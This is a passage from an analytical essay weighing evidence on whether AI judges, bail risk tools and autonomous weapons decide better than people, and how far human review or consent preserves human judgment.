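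It may also be difficult to build a machine that departs from rules in the right cases. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and only added policy arguments for the same result. Posner and Saran suspect that models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, in which judges say they are simply applying the law. In a 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said he would want a person to settle the closest cases, even by tossing a coin, "so we can argue about it". That is a reason to value human involvement, but it doesn't show that a person would decide more accurately.

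### Less tidy tests

Both experiments gave the model a closed file and a choice between two answers. Models have been less reliable on more open-ended questions. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that when models interpreted the ordinary meaning of legal terms, their answers changed with the wording of the question and often disagreed with people's. Posner and Saran also cite a study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers to exactly the same legal question in up to half of the cases. With a robot judge this inconsistent, the outcome of a case could depend on how a clerk phrased the request. Those studies used older models, and GPT-5 still got every answer right when Posner and Saran changed its instructions. But their case had a definite answer in the file, so this doesn't show how consistent GPT-5 would be where the law is unsettled.

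Models can also have biases that a test of sympathy for the defendant would miss. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed several models less than it sways people. But the models showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because somebody has wronged them. That could matter in cases that depend on whether to believe the alleged victim.

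*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Human annotators scored how comprehensive its reasoning was, and the scores had almost no relation to whether it had predicted the court's decision correctly. Across 60 scored answers, the correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The model may be able to argue thoroughly for the wrong result, which would be a problem for Volokh's plan to choose judges by how persuasive their opinions are. The court itself may also have gotten some cases wrong, and the scores don't establish which explanation is right.

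### Predicting who will miss court

Bail decisions provide a firmer test, because a released defendant either turns up in court or doesn't. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't turn up when deciding whom to release before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of several hundred thousand arrests in New York City to train a program to estimate that risk. The program, which was not a language model, used details such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal history.

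According to the study's widely quoted figures, the court could either cut crime by up to 24.7% by jailing as many people as before but choosing them better, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without any rise in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure is less dramatic than it sounds.

The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. When the program would jail someone the judge released, the records show whether he came back to court, but there is no such record when the program would release someone the judge jailed.

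Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, and that cases reach them more or less at random. The program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. They don't have to guess how anyone in either group would have behaved, because all of them were actually released. The program chose whom to jail better than the strict judges did.

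But this comparison only shows that the program is good at choosing *additional* people to jail. To estimate how many more people a court could safely release, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. If a judge jailed someone for a reason missing from the records, such as what the defendant said or how he behaved in court, the assumption would make releasing him look safer than it would have been.

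The program also had the advantage of a single goal. *Judge AI* points out that many New York judges considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, although the statute left these out. Some of their apparent prediction errors may therefore reflect a different aim. Formalists would count that as another failing, but it means the study measures more than judges' skill at prediction.

### Risk scores in real courts

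The gains have been much smaller where courts have actually used risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a score when setting bail. The economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, and that judges gradually went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also went up. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall.

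These scores only advised the judges, who often departed from them. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives some evidence against the argument that the programs would have delivered more if judges had been required to follow the scores. Judges in the trial saw a risk score and recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that seeing them did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail. It also estimated that following the tool alone would generally have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

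The Wisconsin tool was a simple points system, so a better program might have beaten the judge. But real courts had chosen it, while the New York program existed only in a simulation. A government that wants to know what it would gain from automating bail should give trials like Wisconsin's more weight than simulations, and test the program it plans to use.

### The dispute over COMPAS

An average gain also doesn't show who suffers from the errors that remain. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS ratings of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and followed them for two years after their arrest. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, but only about 23% of the white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of the white defendants as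 low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those rated as higher risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. COMPAS's overall accuracy was also similar for both groups, at roughly two-thirds.

Both sides' numbers were correct. An invented example shows how this can happen. A tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the police later rearrest 500 people in group A and 400 in group B.

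| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Share of these whom police rearrest | 70% (350) | 70% (175) |
| Share of people not rearrested who had a high rating | 30% (150 of 500) | 12.5% (75 of 600) |
| Share of people rearrested who had a low rating | 30% (150 of 500) | 56% (225 of 400) |
| Correct ratings overall | 700 | 700 |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups, and a high rating indicates the same risk in each. But among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. Overall accuracy couldn't settle the dispute about COMPAS because it combines two errors that harm different people. Rating a harmless person as dangerous may deprive him of his liberty, while rating a dangerous person as harmless puts the public at risk.

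Better programming would not remove the conflict entirely. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if the groups' rearrest rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, a high rating can't mean the same chance of rearrest in both groups while false high ratings and false low ratings are also equally common in each. Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a closely related result. However much data a court had, it would still have to choose which kind of equality matters more.

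Human judges face the same conflict, since they too are imperfect predictors. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, gave short descriptions of Broward County defendants to people recruited online. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, and their errors were also unequal between Black and white defendants, even when they didn't know anyone's race. This is evidence that removing COMPAS would not remove the unfairness, but it also leaves little reason to buy COMPAS.

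Another weakness of the data is that ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on police and court records, which cover only people the police caught, not everyone who committed a crime. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, two people who behave identically can have different records, and a tool that predicts those records accurately will rate the more heavily policed person as more dangerous.

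### What a court can check

Data on missed court dates has little or none of this weakness, because the court itself sees whether the defendant appears. A court that automated this prediction could discover within months where it was wrong about the defendants it released. To learn about those it would otherwise detain, it could release some of them at random, if it was willing to take the risk.

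Researchers can sometimes test legal interpretation against a known answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) took real contracts, hid a negotiated term, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88%. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, but they still beat every group of people. This answers critics who say that nobody can ever check a machine's reading of a legal text. It is good evidence that models could help courts decide what the parties to an incomplete contract would have agreed to. It doesn't show whether a court should enforce what they agreed to, for instance if one party had misled the other.

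Sentencing has no correct answer that can be discovered and used to check a judge or a machine. A government can count how many burglars reoffend, but a longer sentence might reduce that number and still be more than they deserve. It can also count successful appeals, but these only show what other judges think. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan observe that the legal tasks hardest to evaluate also tend to be those where AI would change the profession most. Judging seems similar, because the decisions that matter most to people often depend on what somebody deserves.

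A court can measure one part of the error in sentencing, inconsistency, without knowing the right sentence. If it gave twenty judges the same burglar's file and their sentences ranged from six months to two years, most of them would have to be wrong. The court could also give a program the same file twenty times, worded differently each time, and see whether its sentences varied less. But if the program answered fourteen months every time, the court would still have to decide by argument whether fourteen months was too long.

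## Whether autonomous weapons would cause fewer wrongful deaths

Armies find it even harder than courts to learn which of their decisions were wrong, because a person killed in an air strike can't tell anyone that he was a civilian. There is therefore little evidence of how well autonomous weapons would perform, and Arkin's prediction that they would kill fewer people wrongly rests mostly on evidence of how badly soldiers behave.

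A killing is wrongful here if the person attacked was not a lawful target, or if the attacker should have expected to kill more civilians than the military gain justified. The laws of war accept some civilian deaths as a side effect of attacks on lawful targets. Civilian death counts therefore don't measure wrongful deaths, though they are often the only figures available.

### How soldiers behave

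People who expect machines to do better often cite US Army surveys of its troops in Iraq. The 2006 survey was the first to ask about ethics, and the Army repeated the questions in 2007. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the answers for both years.

| Soldiers who said that they | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
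|---|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed at civilians | 37% | 34% |
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 44% | 41% |

The 2006 survey also covered 447 Marines. *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* (Wood, 2007) reports that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. The Sun Journal reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

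These answers are evidence against the view that a human presence guarantees respect. They are weaker evidence about wrongful killing, because the questions about the soldiers' own conduct covered only insults, damage to property and hitting people. Warner and colleagues explain that they asked only about such acts to encourage honest answers. The 2006 survey also went to the units that had seen the most combat, so its figures probably overstate misconduct in the army as a whole.

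The survey answers about reporting comrades may matter more. The handbook entry *Warfare* suggests that machines could be more transparent than soldiers, because up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. The 45% figure doesn't match the table, where 56% of soldiers did not say they would report it, though some of those may have been undecided. On either figure, official records must miss some wrongful killings, which makes soldiers look better than they are. Investigators could use a weapon's electronic log to find wrongful killings that a soldier's comrades would hide, provided the army lets investigators read it.

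Arkin's argument also depends on misconduct coming from emotion, which the surveys partly support. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a civilian. When Warner and colleagues adjusted for how much combat each soldier had seen, post-traumatic stress no longer predicted abuse, but combat itself still did, and a machine doesn't get angrier after months under fire.

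But soldiers can improve too. In the winter of 2007–08 a US commander in Iraq had officers lead their own troops in 60-to-90-minute discussions of film scenes, such as a village search in *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 afterwards. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Reports of hitting or kicking civilians fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, though this could be chance. The researchers couldn't randomise the training, and soldiers who had just heard what their officers expected may have answered accordingly. Still, conduct generally got worse the longer troops stayed in Iraq, so the training probably did some good. A machine should therefore have to outperform soldiers who have had such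 training, rather than the soldiers of 2006.

Mistaken identity is a better argument for Arkin's side than soldiers' anger is. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023), which argues against autonomous weapons, cites a finding by the analyst Larry Lewis that close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from human misidentification. A machine that recognised people and vehicles more reliably could prevent many of these deaths. But a soldier who consulted such a machine before firing could also prevent many of them, and machines misidentify people and vehicles too.

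### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, mistaking both for enemy missiles. Three airmen died (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, MIT Technology Review, 2005).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that Patriot batteries received little information from other units. The board also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic procedures and the Army's training, which had taught operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when a pause to check could be fatal. But during the 30-day campaign, the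 Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

The share of alarms that are false depends on this ratio. Suppose a system recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would make about four such mistakes. If the enemy fired only nine missiles, nearly a third of the system's alarms would be false. If the enemy fired 900, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false, although the system would be no better at telling aircraft from missiles. So an army can't assume that the share of false alarms in one campaign will hold in the next.

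Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own report on the Tornado. According to FlightGlobal's summary, the ministry suspected a power failure in the aircraft's identification equipment, which the crew had thought was working. It also blamed the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which referred to its communications with other units, not to whether it chose its own targets.

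The shootings were only partly machine error, because people operated the batteries and the armed forces had set them up badly. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. The board counted eight successes and one probable success in the Patriots' nine engagements with missiles, and no missile harmed coalition forces. The board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, because it expected that Patriots in future wars would have to fight enemy missiles and aircraft at the same time.

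### Weapons that choose targets in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. The New York Times investigated, and other outlets have retold its findings. Operators had directed the drone towards an area, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), from the Norwegian site Tu.no, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe the drone's software then picked the final target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

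The investigators have physical evidence for their view. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage. This is much better evidence than a manufacturer's claim about what its drone can do. But the analysis comes mainly from one side in the war, and the presence of code that could choose a target doesn't prove that it chose this one.

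Even if the investigators are right, these deaths don't show that machines choose targets worse than people. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone struck the wall before it reached its target. A human pilot might have struck it too. If the petrol station was not a lawful target, part of the fault may lie with whoever chose what the software looks for. A single incident also doesn't establish an error rate, because nobody outside the Russian forces knows how many such drones have flown.

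Ukraine also puts AI in its drones. UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) describes software that helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but says the software can't yet fully replace the operator. A Radio Svoboda story by Martyshchenko quotes a user who praises software that spots a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it. That sounds more like help for a pilot than a replacement, although the story's headline translates roughly as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator".

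Much depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A drone that news reports call "AI-guided" may steer itself to a truck its pilot has picked, or it may attack whichever truck it finds. Only the second is an autonomous weapon.

Software that only recommends targets is different again, because an officer still has to decide whether to attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues' *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of MetaConstellation, a program from the American company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radar and social media to detect things such as vehicles, and alerts its users. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and the same must be true of praise. If civilians die because an officer hastily approved a bad recommendation, that is a reason to distrust this arrangement, but it is little evidence about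 a drone that finds its own targets.

The record of autonomous weapons is much shorter once it excludes harm that people planned and carried out with the help of AI. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that some of the most shocking harm to civilians involving AI in current wars was harm that people had planned in detail, using limited software that did exactly what they asked. Armed forces also classify much of what their systems do, which shortens the available record further.

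### Why nobody can make a fair comparison yet

A weapon that recognises tanks reliably might still fail to recognise surrender. Testers can photograph a tank from every angle, in rain and in smoke, and they always know whether the weapon identified it correctly. A surrendering soldier might raise his hands, wave a shirt or throw down his rifle, or he might be too badly hurt to do any of these. Other soldiers pretend to surrender to lure their enemies closer. Testers could stage many such scenes with actors, but they could not be sure of covering the situations the weapon would meet in combat.

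Proportionality is harder to test because, if Asaro is right, testers could check the machine only against people's judgments. Experienced officers may disagree about how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a command post, so a score would measure how closely the machine agreed with the officers the testers had chosen. A weapon's 99% success with tanks therefore gives no reason to trust it in a crowded street, where, as Renic and Schwarz point out, it would face much more complex duties than recognising soldiers in uniform.

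Conroy is more hopeful about what is technically possible. She thinks autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war better than people do, and says they can already be highly reliable at a narrow range of tasks, such as defending ships against missiles with guns. She wants armed forces to test weapons in the setting where they mean to use them, in scenarios that include what the law requires. She worries that they aren't investing enough in such controls. Her argument supports the view that machines could spare more civilians, but whether they will depends on what armed forces choose to build.

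Battle also differs from any test. Renic and Schwarz cite Paddy Walker's warning that data even slightly different from a weapon's training data can confound it. An enemy will create such differences on purpose, for example by changing its camouflage. Engineers can update the weapon frequently, but the version in the field will then not be quite the one that passed the tests.

Detecting rare errors requires many tests. If a weapon attacks the right target in 300 out of 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a weapon with that error rate would have a 5% chance of passing every trial. At that rate, 30,000 attacks would include about 300 on the wrong target. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 realistic trials without an error.

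Comparing battlefield results would not settle whether autonomous weapons cause fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers, because commanders don't assign attacks at random. They will probably send machines to places where targets are easy to recognise, such as open sea or an empty stretch of front, and send soldiers into towns. The machines would then cause fewer civilian deaths per attack even if they were no better than soldiers at the same work. The bail researchers could get around a similar problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, but war has no equivalent comparison.

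Armies also don't count the dead reliably. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemies killed, but nobody fully counted the civilians killed. Renic and Schwarz give estimates of all violent deaths, both fighters and civilians, that range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million. With a range that wide, an army could kill many more or many fewer civilians and nobody could tell from the totals.

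Automated targeting could make counts of wrongful deaths less accurate. Suppose a weapon attacks anyone who carries something long and narrow near a military truck, and the army later checks its victims against that same description. A farmer carrying a shovel would match it, so the army would record him as a fighter and the weapon would appear to make no mistakes. To find the error, somebody would have to identify the dead man independently, often in territory that the army doesn't control.

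### Deaths per strike and deaths in total

The number of people a weapon kills depends partly on how often the army uses it, so even a perfect measure of errors per strike would not determine the total. In a hypothetical example, an army currently kills one civilian for every five strikes, and a new autonomous weapon halves that rate. The army would still kill more civilians overall if it used the new weapon to strike more than twice as often.

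| | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Autonomous weapon, as many strikes | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Autonomous weapon, three times as many strikes | 3,000 | 0.1 | 300 |

Suppose an army's strikes kill 200 civilians a year, and an autonomous weapon would halve the deaths per strike. If the army carries out as many strikes as before, the weapon saves 100 lives a year. If it carries out twice as many, the weapon saves none, and if it carries out three times as many, civilian deaths rise to 300. In general, a weapon that divides deaths per strike by some factor saves lives only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor.

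If an autonomous weapon halved the risk to civilians per strike but the army carried out three times as many strikes, the average civilian would face one and a half times the previous risk. The army could still truthfully advertise the weapon as twice as safe. Simpson and Müller's test would reveal the increase because it is based on the risk each person bears.

But the extra strikes may replace deadlier attacks. If the 2,000 extra strikes replaced artillery attacks that would also have killed one civilian for every five attacks, the total without the weapon would have been 600 deaths, not 200, and the weapon would have halved it. The extra strikes might also end the war sooner. Whether the weapon saves lives therefore depends on what the army would have done without it, including which attacks it would not have made.

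### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

Arkin and others who hope for more humane machines usually have crimes of passion in mind. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz reply that many of the worst killings in history were cold, carried out by organisations that sorted people into categories and killed them by routine. Their examples include the Nazi camps and the Boer War, in which the British swept the country for guerrillas and counted a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. They say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally close to such mass killing, but argue that the weapons share some of the features that made restraint break down.

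These features come from the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. People kill more readily when an authority approves, and a machine that seems more rational than its users may gain a similar authority, so that officers hesitate to challenge it. Routine also weakens restraint, because it divides killing into small technical tasks and gives nobody an occasion to ask whether it is right. Finally, people kill more easily when they have stopped seeing their victims as human. An autonomous weapon treats a person as a pattern in data, and that person can do nothing to show that the pattern is misleading.

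Pressure to kill more of the enemy can raise the number of wrongful deaths. In Vietnam, units were rewarded for high body counts, and American forces came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a possible enemy. With autonomous weapons, a commander under similar pressure could widen the target description from trucks with mounted guns to all trucks. Every drone would apply the change at once, and there would be no soldier to hold fire because he doubted that a driver was an enemy.

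But humans did the killing in all of these cases. The soldiers in Vietnam had the capacity for moral judgment that Renic and Schwarz want to protect, and the system often overcame it. That is good evidence that organisations can destroy restraint, but not that removing people makes that loss worse. A written target description might be easier to control than the attitudes of thousands of soldiers, since an inspector can read it, as investigators in Zaporizhzhia apparently read the drone's code. Authority and routine can also encourage restraint. The ethics training in Iraq passed down the chain of command from a standard script, and reported abuse fell.

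Renic and Schwarz accept that human forces constantly fall short, but they reply that people can at least recognise when to stop, a capacity that machines lack. Warner and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how much this capacity matters. Before the training, 34 of the 397 soldiers had seen a comrade brutalise or mistreat a civilian, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so, so intervention was fairly common where abuse occurred. A force of machines would lose those interventions, but it might also avoid much of the abuse that made them necessary. The loss is more serious if the orders themselves are wrong, because nobody at the scene can refuse them.

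### Whether armies would use force more readily

The American drone programme provides the best evidence that convenient weapons lead to more killing. Officials first defended it as a way to kill the most senior confirmed terrorists, but Renic and Schwarz describe how that standard slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama, who ran the programme as president, later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", an admission that is credible because it reflects badly on him.

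People flew those drones, though, and people approved the strikes. Killing probably became easier because no American pilot was in danger, and an army can have that advantage without autonomous weapons. Autonomy removes a different limit, the number of trained people available to choose targets. In 2021 the US general John Murray asked whether a human could make 100 separate decisions about which robots in a swarm to attack, and whether a human was even necessary. Jamming gives armies another reason to use autonomy, since a drone that picks its own target can continue after it loses contact with its operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will lead armies to stop using people to choose targets at all. A threefold increase in strikes is therefore easy to imagine, although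 nobody has measured one.

The evidence on the other side is weaker. Obama also said that he had imposed substantial reforms, so a government can notice that its standards are slipping and tighten them. Drone strikes may sometimes have replaced bombing raids or ground operations that would have killed more people. And if Riesen is right that armies risking only machines could use non-lethal force, they might intervene more often and still kill fewer people. These are reasons to doubt that more frequent use must mean more deaths, but they don't show that armies would exercise restraint.

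Governments could make it easier to judge whether autonomous weapons reduce wrongful deaths by publishing how many attacks the weapons carry out and letting outsiders investigate who died. Without the number of attacks, a fall in civilian deaths per attack doesn't show whether civilians are safer, because there may also have been more attacks.

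## Whether human review or consent reduces the loss

Courts and armies can have a person review a machine's decisions, and courts can also let people choose whether a machine decides their case. Either arrangement might keep much of the machine's speed and accuracy while preserving some of the value of a human decision. But review helps only if the reviewer uses her own judgment, and consent means little if people who refuse the machine never get a decision.

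### How well people check machines

Automation bias is undue trust in a system's output. It can lead someone to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. People can also trust a system too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's computer correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its answer. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, cites the same incident as an example of too much trust. Training people to avoid both mistakes must be difficult if experts can't agree which one this crew made.

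Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds a teammate then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

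The cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the teammate advising them was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the teammate's level of testing had little effect on the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

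Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better judgment. However, the cadets had also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, about the same as guessing. Someone who is good at recognising aircraft has less reason to change his answer, whatever he thinks of AI. All the participants in the experiment also gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who approves targets from a list drawn up by software may never form a view of his own.

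The evidence on judges is fairly reassuring. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges followed the risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and *Man and machine* finds no sign in the research that judges rely on such tools too much. But judges were not always right to overrule the tools. The review describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues. Some judges did better than the tool, apparently because they noticed aggravating circumstances that it left out. Others did worse, partly because they tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address revealed little about the risk.

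But a judge may find it harder to resist a complete sentence with reasons than a risk score, which is only one consideration among several. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts pieces of student work with deliberately wrong scores. When the score was too harsh, the experts' own marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was labelled as produced by an AI. If judges behave similarly, they may leave part of an excessive sentence in place.

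Human review may work least well for consistently accurate machines, which have the best claim to replace judges. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A judge who has approved 500 sound sentences in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### What a signature preserves

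In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a suit against a state judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI for a ruling, Volokh reported in Reason. The litigant whose case she had ruled on argued that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act and that she had no immunity from being sued. The court held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so she was immune even if the allegation, which nobody has established, was true.

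American judges are immune even when they act maliciously, so the decision gives AI no special protection. Nor does the decision make it proper for a judge to rely wholly on AI. The litigant could still appeal in the state courts or ask for disciplinary proceedings, but he would have to find out what the judge had done, and the ruling may not show how much time the judge spent on the case.

A signature still identifies an official whom the state can discipline and who can refuse to sign an absurd result. But like the judge who always follows the program, she has no reasons of her own to give the burglar for his fourteen months. Crootof warns that a person in this position may become a figurehead, or a scapegoat when something goes wrong. Blaming an official for an error she had no realistic chance of catching wouldn't make anyone answerable for the decision in the sense that matters to Tasioulas.

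Even minimal human review may be enough to satisfy the public. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, similarly found that people rated joint human–AI decisions much like human ones. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token review could make a bad automated process look legitimate. A court that measured its success by public approval would have little reason to pay for more thorough review.

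### Decisions made before anyone approves a strike

A commander who carefully reviews every strike may still depend on a machine for everything he knows about the target. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents would displace human judgment during intelligence analysis, before anyone approves a strike. She means language models that can use tools, remember earlier events and plan their own steps towards a goal. A commander could tell an agent in ordinary words that a truck in the area is carrying a hostage, and ask which truck it is. The agent would then decide which cameras to consult, which of several conflicting reports to rely on, when it had enough evidence and whether to ask a person for help.

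Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor whose information comes from a police officer. The officer reports that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out video evidence of his alibi. If the prosecutor charges the innocent man, the officer's omission is the main explanation, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic thinks human judgment has to be a meaningful part of the explanation for why a target was struck. She considers a person's final approval "little more than window-dressing" if an agent has selected the evidence.

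The comparison is a good reason not to put much faith in the final approval. It doesn't show that a human must select the evidence, because the officer who failed the prosecutor was human too. Commanders have always relied on staff to decide what they need to know. A human analyst may differ from an AI agent because an inquiry can ask her why she left out a report that the truck was full of refugees, and she can take responsibility for the omission. An agent might also produce an explanation, but there would be no human judgment for the inquiry to examine.

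Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents, though the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing them to do work up to "kill chain execution". Existing software does much of what analysts used to do. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Those 20 can't have examined everything the 2,000 did.

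People could monitor the agents as they work, but Davidovic argues that the agents process too much for anyone to follow, so the monitors would need another AI to summarise it. She regards a ban as unrealistic and recommends better testing, along with limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. An army could also require the system to show the commander the strongest evidence against striking each target, with the original images, so that he would have something to judge if he had time to look at it.

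### Reviewing cases, appeals or rules

Having a human review every case seems to reduce the loss most, but courts often lack the resources to do it well. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and Los Angeles court staff spend about four minutes checking each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% of them and awarded less money in another 10%.

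The researchers then asked 66 law students to review such cases, allowing up to ten minutes for each. Some students, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the relevant documents. These students were right 5.3 percentage points more often than the others and worked about 26% faster. They accepted some bad recommendations but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, though this could be chance.

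This is good evidence that people can check a machine's claims when they can compare them with a document. A reviewer can look up the date of a debtor's last payment in seconds. But no document records whether the burglar deserves a fourteen-month sentence, so she could check that only by judging the case herself.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, as Huq pointed out, and these mistakes matter more as machines improve. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 1% of its correct decisions.

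| Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct decisions she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

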